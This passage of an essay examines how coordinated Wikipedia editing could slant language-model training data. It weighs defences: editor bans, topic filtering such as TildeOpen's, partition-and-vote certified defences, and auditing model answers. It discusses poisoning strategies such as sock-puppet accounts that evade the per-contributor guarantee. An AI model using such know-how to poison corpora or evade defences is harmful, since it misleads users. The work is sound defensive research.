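Topic bans punish editors for their conduct. The Arbitration Committee barred eight editors from the topic of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict for behavior such as repeatedly overriding each other's revisions, insulting people and misrepresenting sources, according to The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*. The committee would have no such reason to ban a polite contributor who represents sources accurately.

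The same case introduced a "balanced editing restriction", which addresses the problem more directly. An editor under this restriction may make no more than a third of their edits in any 30 days to pages about the conflict (Bri, 2025, *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*). Israel National News reports that administrators can impose it on people who focus disproportionately on the subject, even if they have broken no rule.

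This restriction is one of the few deployed defences that could work against a group that follows the rules. But it limits the share of an editor's edits that are about the conflict, not the number, so someone can make 50 such edits by correcting 100 spelling mistakes elsewhere. It also treats a historian who writes only about her field the same as a propagandist.

*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* gives a reason to be careful with such rules. It advises researchers not to treat editing from a point of view as a breach of neutrality, because slanted articles tend to attract editors with opposing views and become more moderate as people edit them. Politically mixed groups also produce better articles. Inviting knowledgeable people who disagree might therefore achieve more than removing existing editors, but few such people would be interested in an article about a minor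 dam.

When a group controls a whole edition, the Wikimedia Foundation can intervene from outside. In 2021 it banned seven mainland Chinese users over what it called "security risks", including infiltration of positions with access to personal information, according to *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021). In March 2026 it banned six administrators and highly active editors of the Serbian edition after a controversy over political bias, according to *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026). Researchers had contrasted the Serbian edition with the captured Croatian edition, so an edition that resists capture for years may still need outside help.

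Such bans can end a long campaign at once, but they come after models have trained on the articles. Outsiders who can't read the language must also rely on local informants, who may belong to a rival faction.

### Filtering the corpus

Developers can decide what to train on without waiting for Wikipedia to act. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to flag text that visitors have recently added. They have not tested either idea.

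These ideas were meant for web comments, and the first works badly for Wikipedia, where visitors wrote almost everything. Comparing dates would catch brief vandalism. But if a developer trusted text more the longer it had stood, the filter would favour persistent framing over recent corrections. It would also remove accurate reports of recent events.

Carlini and colleagues also mention trusting only material that appears on many different websites. This would make poisoning harder for a small group, although copies of a Wikipedia article could look like independent confirmation. Applied to text, it would also discard much of what an expert writes about a rare moss, because few other sites cover that moss.

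Some developers have gone further and removed entire topics. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 30 billion parameters that the Latvian company Tilde built for 34 European languages. To keep out Russian state propaganda, the developers first excluded blacklisted websites. The remaining Russian text still contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so they used software to sort the documents into 200 clusters with similar vocabulary. They then deleted every cluster whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

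The filter selects by subject, so it would remove a Russian's essay against the war as well as an article defending it. It could also remove a gay Russian's account of his own life. Carlini and colleagues quote an earlier warning that filters are likely to "censor and erase marginalized experiences". Omission can also frame a subject, and here the developers chose what to omit. The model must now learn about Russian history largely from text in other languages, which has its own slants.

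Tilde's developers could reply that every corpus omits something, and that keeping state propaganda would also have been a choice. This is a reasonable defence of the blacklists, which target particular publishers, but a weaker one of the topic filter, because nobody checked whether each document it deleted was propaganda. The five evaluation benchmarks test grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge, so they do not show whether the filter made the model's answers about Russia fairer.

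Topic filters can also make a small group more influential. Suppose a corpus has 100 documents about a battle, and a group slanted 5 of them. If the filter removes 80 of the other 95 but misses the 5 because their vocabulary is unusual, the group's share rises from 5 to 25 percent.

A less drastic option is to compare language editions, as researchers did by hand for the article on Jasenovac. A developer could have a model make these comparisons and flag any article that differs greatly from its counterparts in other languages. But the edition that differs may be the only one whose editors can read the local sources, and the method fails if editors have translated the slanted text into other languages.

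### Limiting what one contributor can do

A developer could limit how much influence any one person has instead of judging the text. The simplest way would be to cap each contributor's share of an article. Suppose an expert wrote 800 of the 1,000 words in the article on a rare moss. If nobody may supply more than a third of the text that is kept, the developer can keep only 100 of her words alongside the 200 by others, and loses 70 percent of the article.

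A cap would do the most damage where a few people do most of the work. *Countering Underproduction of Peer Produced Goods* (Champion and Hill, 2025) found that experienced Wikipedia contributors tend to work on articles whose quality is low relative to their popularity. A cap would discard much of this work.

A more sophisticated method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed it for image classifiers. It has three steps:

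1. Divide the training examples into *k* parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every model the same question and take the most popular answer.

Each example is in only one part, so adding or removing it can change only one vote. If the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the result is safe against any change to

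$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

parts, provided that the leading answer wins ties. (Otherwise, subtract 1 from the lead before halving it.) Every vote that changes sides reduces the lead by two, which is why the formula halves it.

In the original method, a contributor with 100 edits could reach all 50 parts of a corpus. To limit the influence of each contributor rather than each example, a developer would have to put all of a contributor's writing in the same part. Five hostile contributors could then control at most five of the 50 models, one trained on each part, however much they wrote. If the models voted on whether a description of the dam should open with its electricity or the flooded villages, five contributors who wanted the villages could change at most five votes.

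| Votes without the hostile text (electricity–villages) | Worst case with it | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 35–15 | 30–20 | Electricity |
| 31–19 | 26–24 | Electricity |
| 30–20 | 25–25 | Depends on the rule for ties |
| 28–22 | 23–27 | Villages |

The developer sees only the votes after any hostile text has gone in, but the guarantee also covers removing contributors. If the observed vote is 31–19, removing any five could not have changed the winner.

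The method reduces accuracy. Levine and Feizi split a standard collection of 50,000 small pictures into 50 parts. The individual models classified 56 percent of test pictures correctly, and their vote was right for 70 percent. For half of the test pictures, the vote was provably certain to stay correct even if an attacker added or removed up to nine training examples. With 250 parts, the vote's accuracy fell to 56 percent because each model had so few pictures to learn from. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models in a fixed pattern, but it still relies on splitting the data and voting.

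The method has further problems for large language models. A developer would have to run 50 models, each trained on only a fiftieth of the corpus, to answer each question. If the corpus has 50 documents about a minor dam, a typical model would train on one of them, and many would train on none, so their votes would be guesses. Voting also requires a short list of possible answers, whereas an assistant writes paragraphs.

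Wikipedia articles are also hard to divide by contributor, because several people may have written a single sentence. Copies of a contributor's text on other websites could end up in other parts of the divided data and break the guarantee.

Hidden accounts break it too. If the five contributors secretly run six accounts each, the developer sees 30 people. Assigned at random, their accounts would reach about 23 of the 50 parts on average:

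$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{30}\right) \approx 23$$

Electricity would then need at least 49 of the 50 votes to be safe.

Requiring proof of identity would make extra accounts harder to run, but it could put honest volunteers in danger, because a register of their real names would help prosecutors who wanted to find them. In November 2026 Russian prosecutors warned the Wikimedia Foundation that they might declare it "undesirable". Meduza's *Wikipedia editors in Russia could face prosecution* (2026) explains the risk to editors in the country, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia warns it could ban Wikimedia as ‘undesirable organisation’* (2026) adds that Russians living abroad could be at risk.

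### Auditing the finished model

Developers can also look for slanted answers without knowing who wrote the training text. An auditor would choose a subject, ask about it in many wordings with web search turned off, and record features of the answers, such as what comes first and what is missing. Repeating the questions with each new version of the model would show any changes in the answers.

The studies of political stances and state media have already used the main ingredients, namely varied wordings and repeated tests on newer models.

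Suppose an auditor collects 200 answers from each model, and 30 percent of last year's model's answers open with the flooded villages, compared with 45 percent of this year's (invented figures). If the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 percentage points, so a 15-point rise would be unlikely to be due to chance. Answers to similar questions are not fully independent, so the true uncertainty is larger, and the auditor should use wordings that differ substantially. The auditor should also check several comparable dams. If answers about all of them changed, the cause is probably a general change in training rather than edits to one article.

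An audit can detect persistent framing because it measures the result, whether or not anyone broke a rule. But it will miss a slant already present in the earlier version. It also cannot distinguish a campaign from a real change in what newspapers report, unless the developer can trace the answers to particular edits. Nobody can audit millions of subjects this closely. Auditors would probably start with famous ones, where a small group has the least influence, but it might be better to pick obscure subjects on which Wikipedia supplies much of the text and a few accounts wrote most of the article.

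Those accounts will often belong to honest experts, so someone should read the sources behind a flagged article rather than have it removed automatically. If the article is unfair, the developer can ask Wikipedia's editors to look at it, which also helps human readers. Changing the model's answers directly through post-training would be faster, but a few employees would then choose the framing, without a public page history where anyone could check their work.
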